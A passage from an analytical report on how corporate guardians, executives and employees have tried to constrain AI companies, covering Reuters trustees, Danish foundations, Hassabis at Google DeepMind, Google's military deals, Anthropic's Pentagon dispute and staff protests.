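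The first test came within a year. In March 1982, Murdoch asked Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, to resign. Evans refused at first but left several days later. The independent directors never voted on his dismissal because he had formally resigned. Evans was supposed to be free to run the paper within an annual budget, but he complained in his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* that he never received one. Directors who meet a few times a year can veto a dismissal, but they can do little to help an editor whose owner has made the job impossible.

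The directors did have some power. In January 2013 they declined to approve Murdoch's choices for both editorships, apparently because they feared he would merge the papers. The two men served as acting editors for months before the directors confirmed them. The conditions lasted 41 years, until February 2022, when the culture secretary released the company from them at its request.

In 2007 Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, for about $5 billion. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones before the sale, worried about interference, so Murdoch agreed to a committee of five outsiders who had to approve the hiring and firing of the top editors. No government backed the agreement, and the Bancrofts gave up control when they sold, so enforcement was left to the committee.

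Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned with a large severance payment four months after the deal closed. The committee complained that it had heard about the resignation too late to have a say, but then approved Murdoch's choice of successor. As in London, a rule about dismissal did not protect an editor who could be persuaded to resign.

The *Journal* has nevertheless published stories that hurt its owner. In 2015 its reporter John Carreyrou exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, in which Murdoch had invested about $125 million. Its founder asked Murdoch to stop the story, but he refused. He lost nearly all of the money. Nothing suggests that the committee played a part, so the episode is better evidence that an owner's restraint or a newsroom's reputation can protect reporting than that the 2007 agreement can.

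The news agency Reuters has a stronger arrangement. The newspapers that owned it adopted trust principles in 1941 to protect its independence and freedom from bias. When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, a separate company run by trustees received a single Founders Share. The share lets the trustees outvote all other shareholders to defend the principles. The rules also barred anyone from owning 15% or more of Reuters.

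In 2008 the Thomson family of Canada wanted to combine its information company with Reuters and own more than half of the combined company. The deal needed the trustees' consent. They waived the ownership limit for the family in return for its promise to support the principles, and the Founders Share carried over to the new company. This could be seen as a successful negotiation, or as the trustees giving up their main rule the first time a serious buyer asked. As far as is known, the trustees have never used their overriding vote.

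The Reuters trustees look a lot like the guardians Fried and Reiter describe, because they can overrule investors for reasons other than profit. The most likely reason the trustees and investors have gone so long without conflict is that customers pay Reuters for unbiased news, so its principles rarely cost investors much. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a safety measure that its business customers also want.

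### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many Danish companies, enough for statistical studies. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues found that these companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. A widely quoted estimate from this research is that about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. In an earlier study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies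 performed at least as well as the rest. Many economists would have expected them to do worse, because nobody at a foundation gets rich from running the company well.

These studies compare companies whose founders chose different owners, so they can't show that foundation ownership causes companies to survive. Founders usually give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 new companies reach the age of 20 and 10 reach 40. If founders gave away only companies that were already 20 years old, a third of those would reach 40 even if the foundation made no difference. Compared with all new companies, foundation-owned companies would then seem more than three times as likely to reach 40. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure how good the business was when the founder gave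 it away.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also compared the foundation-owned companies with one another. Using data on more than 100 of them from 2003 to 2008, they found better financial performance where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. That does not favour OpenAI's arrangement, in which most directors sit on both boards. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, and overlapping boards might affect safety differently.

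Fried and Reiter argue that none of this should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to pay for medical research, and the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs them to run a school, so both want their companies to make money. But OpenAI's Foundation might have to stop a profitable product. The Danish evidence shows that people who choose their own successors can own a company for generations without ruining it, but it gives little idea whether they would give up a large profit to prevent harm to outsiders.

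Guardians with enough votes can replace a board. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's directors over how quickly to renew the board, after the company had lost ground to a rival in obesity drugs. The chairman and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the company. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation got its way, though it acted for commercial reasons that other shareholders could at least understand.

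Hershey's history shows a risk of relying on public officials, who can hold guardians to their purpose but can also push them towards what voters want at the time. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company, which was unpopular locally, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop it. The trust abandoned the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that this cost Hershey's shareholders, including the trust, about $2.7 billion.

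### Which features go with survival?

| Guardians | Who owns the shares | Who can enforce the terms | Who chooses successors | Guardians' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's directors | Unilever, then Magnum | The directors, but mostly not on the company's behalf | The directors, until Magnum stepped in | Paid by the parent |
| *Times* national directors | Murdoch's company | The British government, until 2022 | The company, with the sitting directors' approval | Paid by the owner |
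| *Wall Street Journal* committee | Murdoch's company | The committee | Mainly the committee | Paid by the owner |
| Reuters trustees | Investors and the Thomson family, but the trustees hold one decisive share | The trustees, by voting | The trustees, with outsiders helping to vet candidates | Paid by the company |
| Danish foundations | The foundation holds most of the votes | The foundation, by voting; a state authority supervises it | Varies; a scientific academy elects Carlsberg's | Dividends |

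The longest-lasting arrangements give the guardians decisive votes, so they don't have to persuade a court that somebody broke a promise. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and the *Journal* instead had an agreement with an owner who controlled nearly everything else, much as DeepMind's founders did after 2014. *The Times* falls in between, since its guardians had no decisive votes but did have the government's backing. Its conditions lasted four decades but did not save Evans's job.

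Letting guardians choose their own successors makes less difference than one might expect. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had that right and the Reuters trustees have it, but the results have been opposite.

Independent funding probably matters more. Unilever could stop paying the Ben & Jerry's foundation in the middle of a lawsuit, but nobody can cut off a foundation that owns a large part of the company and has its own savings. Caputo makes a similar point about the US Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest from its securities and doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget. He proposes that AI companies set aside money for their safety teams that doesn't depend on the company's growth. But guardians who rely on dividends have a reason to want profits.

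These few cases are weak evidence because votes, money and a friendly owner tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A founder who gives guardians the votes usually wants them to prevail, and a buyer who offers only a contract may already be planning to get around it. The surviving guardians' missions also seldom cost their companies much money.

OpenAI's nonprofit board held all the votes in 2023 and still gave way, which suggests that votes alone are not enough. Whoever controls Carlsberg keeps its breweries and brands, which make up much of its value, but much of an AI company's value is in its researchers, who can leave for a competitor.

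## What have executives who stayed inside been able to decide?

Most guardians at older companies had legal rights but little say in daily business. After Google ended the talks on DeepMind's independence, Hassabis had no such rights against his employer, but he ran its most important research from 2023 to 2026. Those years are the best test so far of his claim that someone inside the company can help decide safety questions as they arise.

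### What Hassabis gained by staying

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and made Hassabis head of the combined group. According to The Verge, Pichai wrote that Hassabis would lead development of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". In October 2024 Google put him in charge of the team behind its Gemini app.

If DeepMind had been independent, Google Brain would have gone on building models without it, and even a very cautious DeepMind board could not have delayed a Google product. By staying, Hassabis gained influence over much more of what Google released, but he also took on the job of catching up with OpenAI.

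Safety research grew under him. In early 2024 Google DeepMind set up an organisation for AI safety and alignment under the computer scientist Anca Dragan. That August, researchers there wrote that their AGI safety team had grown by more than a third in 2023 and by about as much again so far in 2024. This growth took substantial spending, but it is not evidence that any product changed.

The company also wrote its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in these years. The April 2026 revision raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. This change shows that the pressure of the race has not weakened every rule at every company, although Anthropic had narrowed its own requirement on insiders eleven months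 earlier. But under the 2025 versions of Google's policy, internal councils made up entirely of employees approve the plan for a model nearing a dangerous threshold.

### Did safety change a release?

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, but did not say that the evaluation had changed anything. Three other cases come closer to showing such a change.

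The first was Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow rules and cite evidence, and described in September 2022. In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told TIME that Sparrow might get a limited release that year and that it was right to be cautious. DeepMind never released it. Hassabis had been able to hold a product back while no other company was selling one, but within months of the interview he was running Google's effort to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

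In December 2023 Google announced its first Gemini models but held back the largest, Ultra, for about two months. In the announcement, Pichai and Hassabis gave safety checks as a reason, including attempts by outside testers to make the model misbehave. Two months was a long time for a company that was behind. But Google also said it was still refining the model, so it might have needed the time anyway.

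In August 2025 Google's tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was getting close to being able to give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. Google released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. The framework worked as intended, and the burden on Google was modest. Google had done worse earlier that year with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when British lawmakers complained that the model's safety report was late.

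None of these cases shows Hassabis personally overruling someone who wanted to go faster. It is also unclear how much he was still deciding by August 2026, when he handed over to Koray Kavukcuoglu. He told staff then that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and other leaders, "as they have been for a while" (Pichai and Hassabis). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases.

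The clearest staged release came after he had left the post. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws. Such a model could also help attackers (Business Today, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*). Google therefore gave it first to a limited group of people who defend computer systems and said it would refine the safeguards before offering it more widely (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, 2026).

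One could credit Hassabis for this, who built up the teams and policy his successor inherited, or conclude that Google didn't need him in charge to be careful. Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos, so by October Google was following an industry practice and gave up less by waiting.

### What happened to the promise about weapons

Hassabis's record on military use is easier to judge, because he and Google made their promises in public. DeepMind's founders made a ban on military use a condition of the sale in 2014. In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles in which it said it would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. A month later Hassabis, Suleyman and their co-founder Shane Legg signed a public pledge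 never to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Google removed the language on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change in a blog post that day. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. They said Google would still respect international law and human rights, and would check that the benefits of a project substantially outweighed its risks.

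This is Hassabis's complaint about bright lines applied to a real case, and it has some merit. Russia had invaded Ukraine since Google wrote its principles, and a rule against all weapons work also rules out such work for a country that is defending itself. But the 2018 principles had expressly allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training, so deleting the list opened up only what it had forbidden. Google also replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a balancing test that it applies to itself.

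On the same day, Google DeepMind published a stronger version of its safety framework. The framework covers what a model can do and whether someone might steal or misuse it, but has little bearing on what a lawful customer such as an army does with it. A company can therefore become more careful about one kind of harm while dropping its limits on another, and the growth of its safety team is poor evidence of whether it has kept those limits.

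About a week later, at a summit in Paris, Hassabis told Axios that the people a technology affects should have a say in how companies deploy it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reports. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The limit to lawful purposes excludes some uses, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. Google's staff also can't easily watch what happens on a classified network.

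If Hassabis objected to the April deal, he did so in private. He can't easily say that others overruled him in 2025, because he put his name to the argument for the change. He may sincerely have changed his mind, and he may have been right to. But outsiders can't tell an insider persuaded by events from one who has given in, and the promise is gone in both cases. The worked example earlier in the report counted only insiders who yield to pressure, but its *b* should also include those who are persuaded.

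### Anthropic refuses

Anthropic faced the same demand and responded differently. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court petition. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

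The dispute became public in February 2026. On 4 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed:

- In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported the ruling. Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

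- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

The second ruling matters more in practice because one valid designation is enough to keep contractors away. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive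 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who wants to bind an AI company in advance. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after delivering it. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

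National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* argues that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A charter or trust that forbade certain military uses would presumably not protect a company, because the court treated the source of a restriction as irrelevant. Earlier sections treated law as the constraint companies find hardest to escape, but here the government used it to punish a company for keeping a restriction.

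By refusing, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract it had won in 2025, worth at most $200 million over two years, or roughly 2% a year of its 2025 revenue. Losing the contractors probably cost more. But the rest of the federal government can still buy from Anthropic, and according to a Business Today headline, the company has expanded its agreement with the agency that does much of the government's purchasing. Nobody could have known in February that the damage would be this limited. The refusal was a costly decision by the standard this report has used for boards and trusts, and Anthropic has kept to it for nine months.

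### Written terms, values or control?

| Company | Earlier written limit | Who could drop it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 principles on weapons and surveillance | Google's management | Dropped the limits in 2025 and signed the classified deal in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Ban on military use in its usage policy | OpenAI's management | Dropped the ban in January 2024 and signed a similar deal |
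| Anthropic | Usage policy for government customers | Anthropic's management | Gave up most restrictions and kept two |

Written terms explain little of the difference. All three companies wrote their own limits and could remove them. In February 2026, the month the dispute became public, Anthropic abandoned its written promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. The same leaders kept another written commitment, so its being in writing can't explain why they kept it.

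The wording of Anthropic's usage policy may have helped in a smaller way. The Pentagon had already accepted the policy, so Anthropic could keep its limits by refusing a change. Google had deleted its pledge a year earlier, so it would have had to ask for new restrictions from a customer that had just blacklisted a supplier over similar ones.

That leaves values and control, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Amodei cared enough about the two limits to risk the company's standing with the government, but he could act on that because he ran the whole company and his board did not stop him. Anthropic's trust contributed little, since its appointees did not become a majority of the board until April.

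Hassabis ran a division and did not have the power to block the deal. Even if he had agreed with Amodei on every point and had argued, threatened to resign or gone to the press, Pichai could still have signed it. Google's founders, whose votes control the company, could have refused the deal, but they let it go ahead.

OpenAI's decision makes it harder to explain the outcomes by control alone. It signed even though its nonprofit parent had the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Control seems to determine whose values count, and the outcome then depends on what those values are. Commercial interest also plays a part, because Anthropic recruits and sells on its reputation for caution, while Google wants government customers for its large cloud business. Three companies are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The evidence does suggest that an executive with good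 values should not expect to prevail on a question like this if a superior disagrees.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive post

When Google moved Hassabis to the role of chair on 5 August 2026, Kavukcuoglu took over model development, frontier research and the Gemini app as senior vice president. According to the two memos, Hassabis now advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on AGI strategy.

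Hassabis told staff that the decision was his own and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". That is believable, because he had published his plan for an American standards body only weeks before and may think he can do more for safety by persuading governments than by managing releases. Google was also under strain, as its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several leading researchers had left for competitors.

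Hassabis's authority seems to have shrunk gradually. In June 2025 Google had given Kavukcuoglu a second post as chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. An engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Others complained that they seldom saw him, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was in the office and closely involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and visited California regularly.

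Staff disagreed about what the change meant. Some wondered whether Google would eventually phase Hassabis out. Some told Axios that DeepMind was losing influence, since a senior vice president now leads it instead of a chief executive. Google denied that power was moving from London to California. These accounts are anonymous and come from people who were upset, and titles can mislead, but no one disputes the reporting line.

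Events since then fit the staff's reading better than Google's, at least for Hassabis himself. In a Financial Times interview, published in Spanish by Acento as *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, Kavukcuoglu said he still works closely with Hassabis but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities no longer centre on research into frontier language models. Those models raise most of the safety questions that Hassabis had wanted to be present for.

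Kavukcuoglu moved to California in 2025 to be nearer the company's leaders, Brin in particular. He also helps settle disputes between Google's teams over its scarce AI chips, and so helps decide what the teams can build. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero". He credited Google's recent progress to AI systems that help improve their successors, and said Google would never entirely give up human oversight of that process.

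The executive who gave that last assurance was describing his own intentions, and he is under heavy pressure. Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day this autumn, after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. Kavukcuoglu, Pichai and Brin will mostly decide whether Google keeps a slow human check on a process that is helping it win.

When a trustee steps down, the next trustee gets the same powers. Hassabis's influence rested on his Nobel prize, his history with Google and the loyalty of his staff, none of which he could pass on to a successor. He left the post without any public sign of a quarrel over safety, but Pichai chose the person who now decides about Google's models.

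Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and one of his most senior colleagues, instead left on the same day to start a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He was thinking more of scientific research than of safety, but he evidently thought a different corporate form would give him freedom that seniority at Google had not.

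### Suleyman at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman has tried more of these approaches than anyone else in this history. He pressed Google for an ethics board, left in 2022, and co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Inflection's legal form did not stop them from moving to a company without a public benefit purpose.

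He has run Microsoft's AI division since then, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* (August 2026). In November 2025, shortly after new terms with OpenAI let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, he set up a team to work on what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. THE Journal reported that models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The name suggests that Suleyman's ideas have reached company policy, which is more than his years of negotiating with Google achieved. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the code has not yet required Microsoft to give anything up. The company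 plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code also covers human control of the model but leaves open what people may use it for. Microsoft signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified use, much like Google's. A model that always obeys its operators is compatible with such a deal, and arguably more useful under it. The code would protect better against a system that escapes control than against an order its designers would once have refused.

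### Being at the table and having the decision

An executive who is present hears about a plan early, can point out a danger that others have missed, and can make colleagues explain themselves. This helps a good deal when the others are undecided or ill-informed. An executive with power can decide even when the others disagree. As chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis had both a voice and the power to decide on much of the research, but on military contracts he had at most a voice. As chair, he still takes part in discussions but has handed over most of the decisions.

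Influence is easy to confuse with the power to decide while everyone agrees, because the executive argues for caution and the company is cautious. The difference becomes visible only when the executive says no and a superior says yes. Neither Google nor Hassabis has publicized a case after 2019 in which the company gave way to him in such a disagreement.

Defenders of inside influence can fairly reply that the public would not see its successes, only the models that companies release and the internal arguments that people lose. A company that cancels a dangerous project has no reason to announce that it nearly went ahead, and its lawyers may prefer that nobody write it down. If an executive boasted about stopping a colleague's plan, colleagues would soon share fewer plans with them.

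Outsiders could learn very little about an executive's effect on safety even from a complete absence of disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year without a certain executive and a 1% chance with that person there. The executive has halved the risk, but the chance of ten years without a disaster rises only from about 82% to about 90%. Someone who began with even odds on whether the executive made this difference should, after ten such years, put the probability at about 53%.

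The same arithmetic applies to a board that has quietly prevented something. Boards have an advantage only because they tend to leave a record, and executives could choose to leave a comparable one. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and other airlines learn from the reports without knowing who made the mistake. An AI company could similarly log each launch that someone delayed for safety, with the reason and length of the delay, and let an outside body publish the log a year later.

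## How much can employees change from inside?

Most employees at an AI company are not in the meetings where launches and contracts are decided. They can object to a decision or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked when each improves a declining organisation.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman called leaving "exit" and objecting "voice". A credible threat to leave can strengthen an objection, because managers listen more to someone they might lose. But when people leave, the objections may stop. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, and they were also the ones most likely to complain. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign, those who remain may object less.

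Loyalty makes people stay and argue longer than they otherwise would. This gives their arguments more time to have an effect, but managers can ignore someone they know will never leave.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organisation doesn't protect people from it if its failures harm everyone. Unlike a customer who leaves a bad shop, a researcher who resigns from an AI company still has to live with what it builds. Researchers may therefore stay for fear that things would get worse without them. Hirschman was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them. Even so, he thought it might be worth having some doubters inside a government when a disastrous crisis came, which is close to Hassabis's argument for staying at Google.

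Leading AI researchers are costly to replace, so their threats to leave should influence company policy. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Nolan reports that Google paid some staff large bonuses to stay. Employees told her that people were leaving because Google had fallen behind or because they wanted shares in companies about to go public. These exits hurt Google but didn't press it to change its policy on military work, because a threat to leave changes a policy only if managers know which policy would make the person stay.

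### Two protests at Google

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and to promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. Google defended the contract at first, but in June it said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

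The protesters had therefore changed a costly decision, which no safety board at Google is known to have done. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google removed its limits on weapons in 2025.

Staff tried again in 2026. In March, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In April, when news of Google's classified Pentagon deal leaked, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that Google signed the deal a few hours later, when the number of signatures had passed 600. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

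Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, looks at why the second protest failed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told her that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Many employees did not know about the deal because management never announced it. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, roughly 0.5% of the workforce at Google's parent, Alphabet, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven letter.

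Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could have lost contracts, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them.

OpenAI's staff got a little further with their own company's deal. Employees protested, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's published terms, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance. The boycott makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the staff.

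### One researcher's campaign

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who would be hard to replace and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

He first gathered signatures from about 250 colleagues on a petition asking Dean to resist a deal. He also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on the brief made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google, so the campaign may have slowed the deal.

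Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body of seven people, two of them from Google's cloud business, would examine contracts and could delay each by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff. Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches. This was a small trustless structure, although Turner still had to trust the chief scientist to appoint the members.

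Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. Hassabis asked Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred Turner to subordinates, who seemed keen but said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling him that Google would never sign such a deal. Google signed in late April, and Turner resigned. He knew of only one other person who had left over it, a director working on Android security.

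Turner had avoided depending on a group. Members can't be sure that the others will follow through, and a company can offer some of them money to stay. Suppose a plan needs five people and each has an 80% chance of following through. All five will do so only about a third of the time. But a plan that relies on one person fails if that person won't make the threat. Dean left Google in August, more than three months after the deal. Turner thinks Dean honoured the pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that nothing public connects the departure to the deal.

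The experience convinced Turner that Hassabis has the argument about trustless structures backwards. He writes that a person trying to influence decisions from inside faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with shares, friendships and a self-image to protect. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. This counts somewhat against his view, because it suggests that internal objections can still stop a project whose purpose is obvious. They are less likely to stop a deal that lets the customer choose the purpose later.

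### The union at DeepMind

In May 2026 some of DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind who voted backed the move. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. According to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, the staff seeking recognition wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

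Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A union official complained that Google had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. At the start of December staff were still waiting to vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number the union would represent at 1,200.

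Winning the ballot would not force Google to discuss its work with the Pentagon. When the Committee imposes recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. Staff could also strike, but the law protects strikes over employees' own terms and duties much better than strikes over an employer's choice of customers. The right to refuse a project concerns employees' own work, so it may be the most useful of the unions' demands.

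That right would be hard to use on a general-purpose model, because an engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning also improves it for the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori worked on electricity grids at DeepMind and still felt complicit in military work. She stayed for a year to organise colleagues, then resigned in October. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

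### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Fortune's sources also said that nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. Even the full amount would soon have become a small share of OpenAI's computing power, because the promise was for a fifth of the 2023 total. If that total had tripled in a year, the team's share would have been less than 7%.

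Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. The company broke up Leike's team. By October 2024, Caputo writes, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the company replaced its board.

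OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team failed much as an incomplete contract would. The company had not written down a schedule, and the people who interpreted the promise also controlled the chips and wanted them for products. Jan Leike led the team and had a strong reputation, but he had no power to enforce the promise. Within two weeks of resigning, he was leading similar work at Anthropic.

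### Which demands worked?

| Case | Demand | Staff involved | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | End Maven and stay out of warfare | About 4,000 | Petition, resignations, publicity | Google did not renew the contract; its limits on weapons lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Deliver the promised computing power | One team | Its leaders could leave | Far less than 20%; the team broke up |
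| OpenAI, 2026 | Better terms with the Pentagon | Not known | Protest, a senior resignation, a customer boycott | An apology and renegotiation |
| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Over 580, later about 1,000 | Petition | Google signed |
| Turner, 2026 | Binding limits and a review body | One organiser, about 250 petitioners | Dean might threaten to leave | Possibly some delay, but no binding limits |
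| DeepMind union, 2026 | A weapons ban, an ethics body, a right to refuse projects | 1,000 to 1,200 eligible | A legal ballot, perhaps strikes | Not yet decided |

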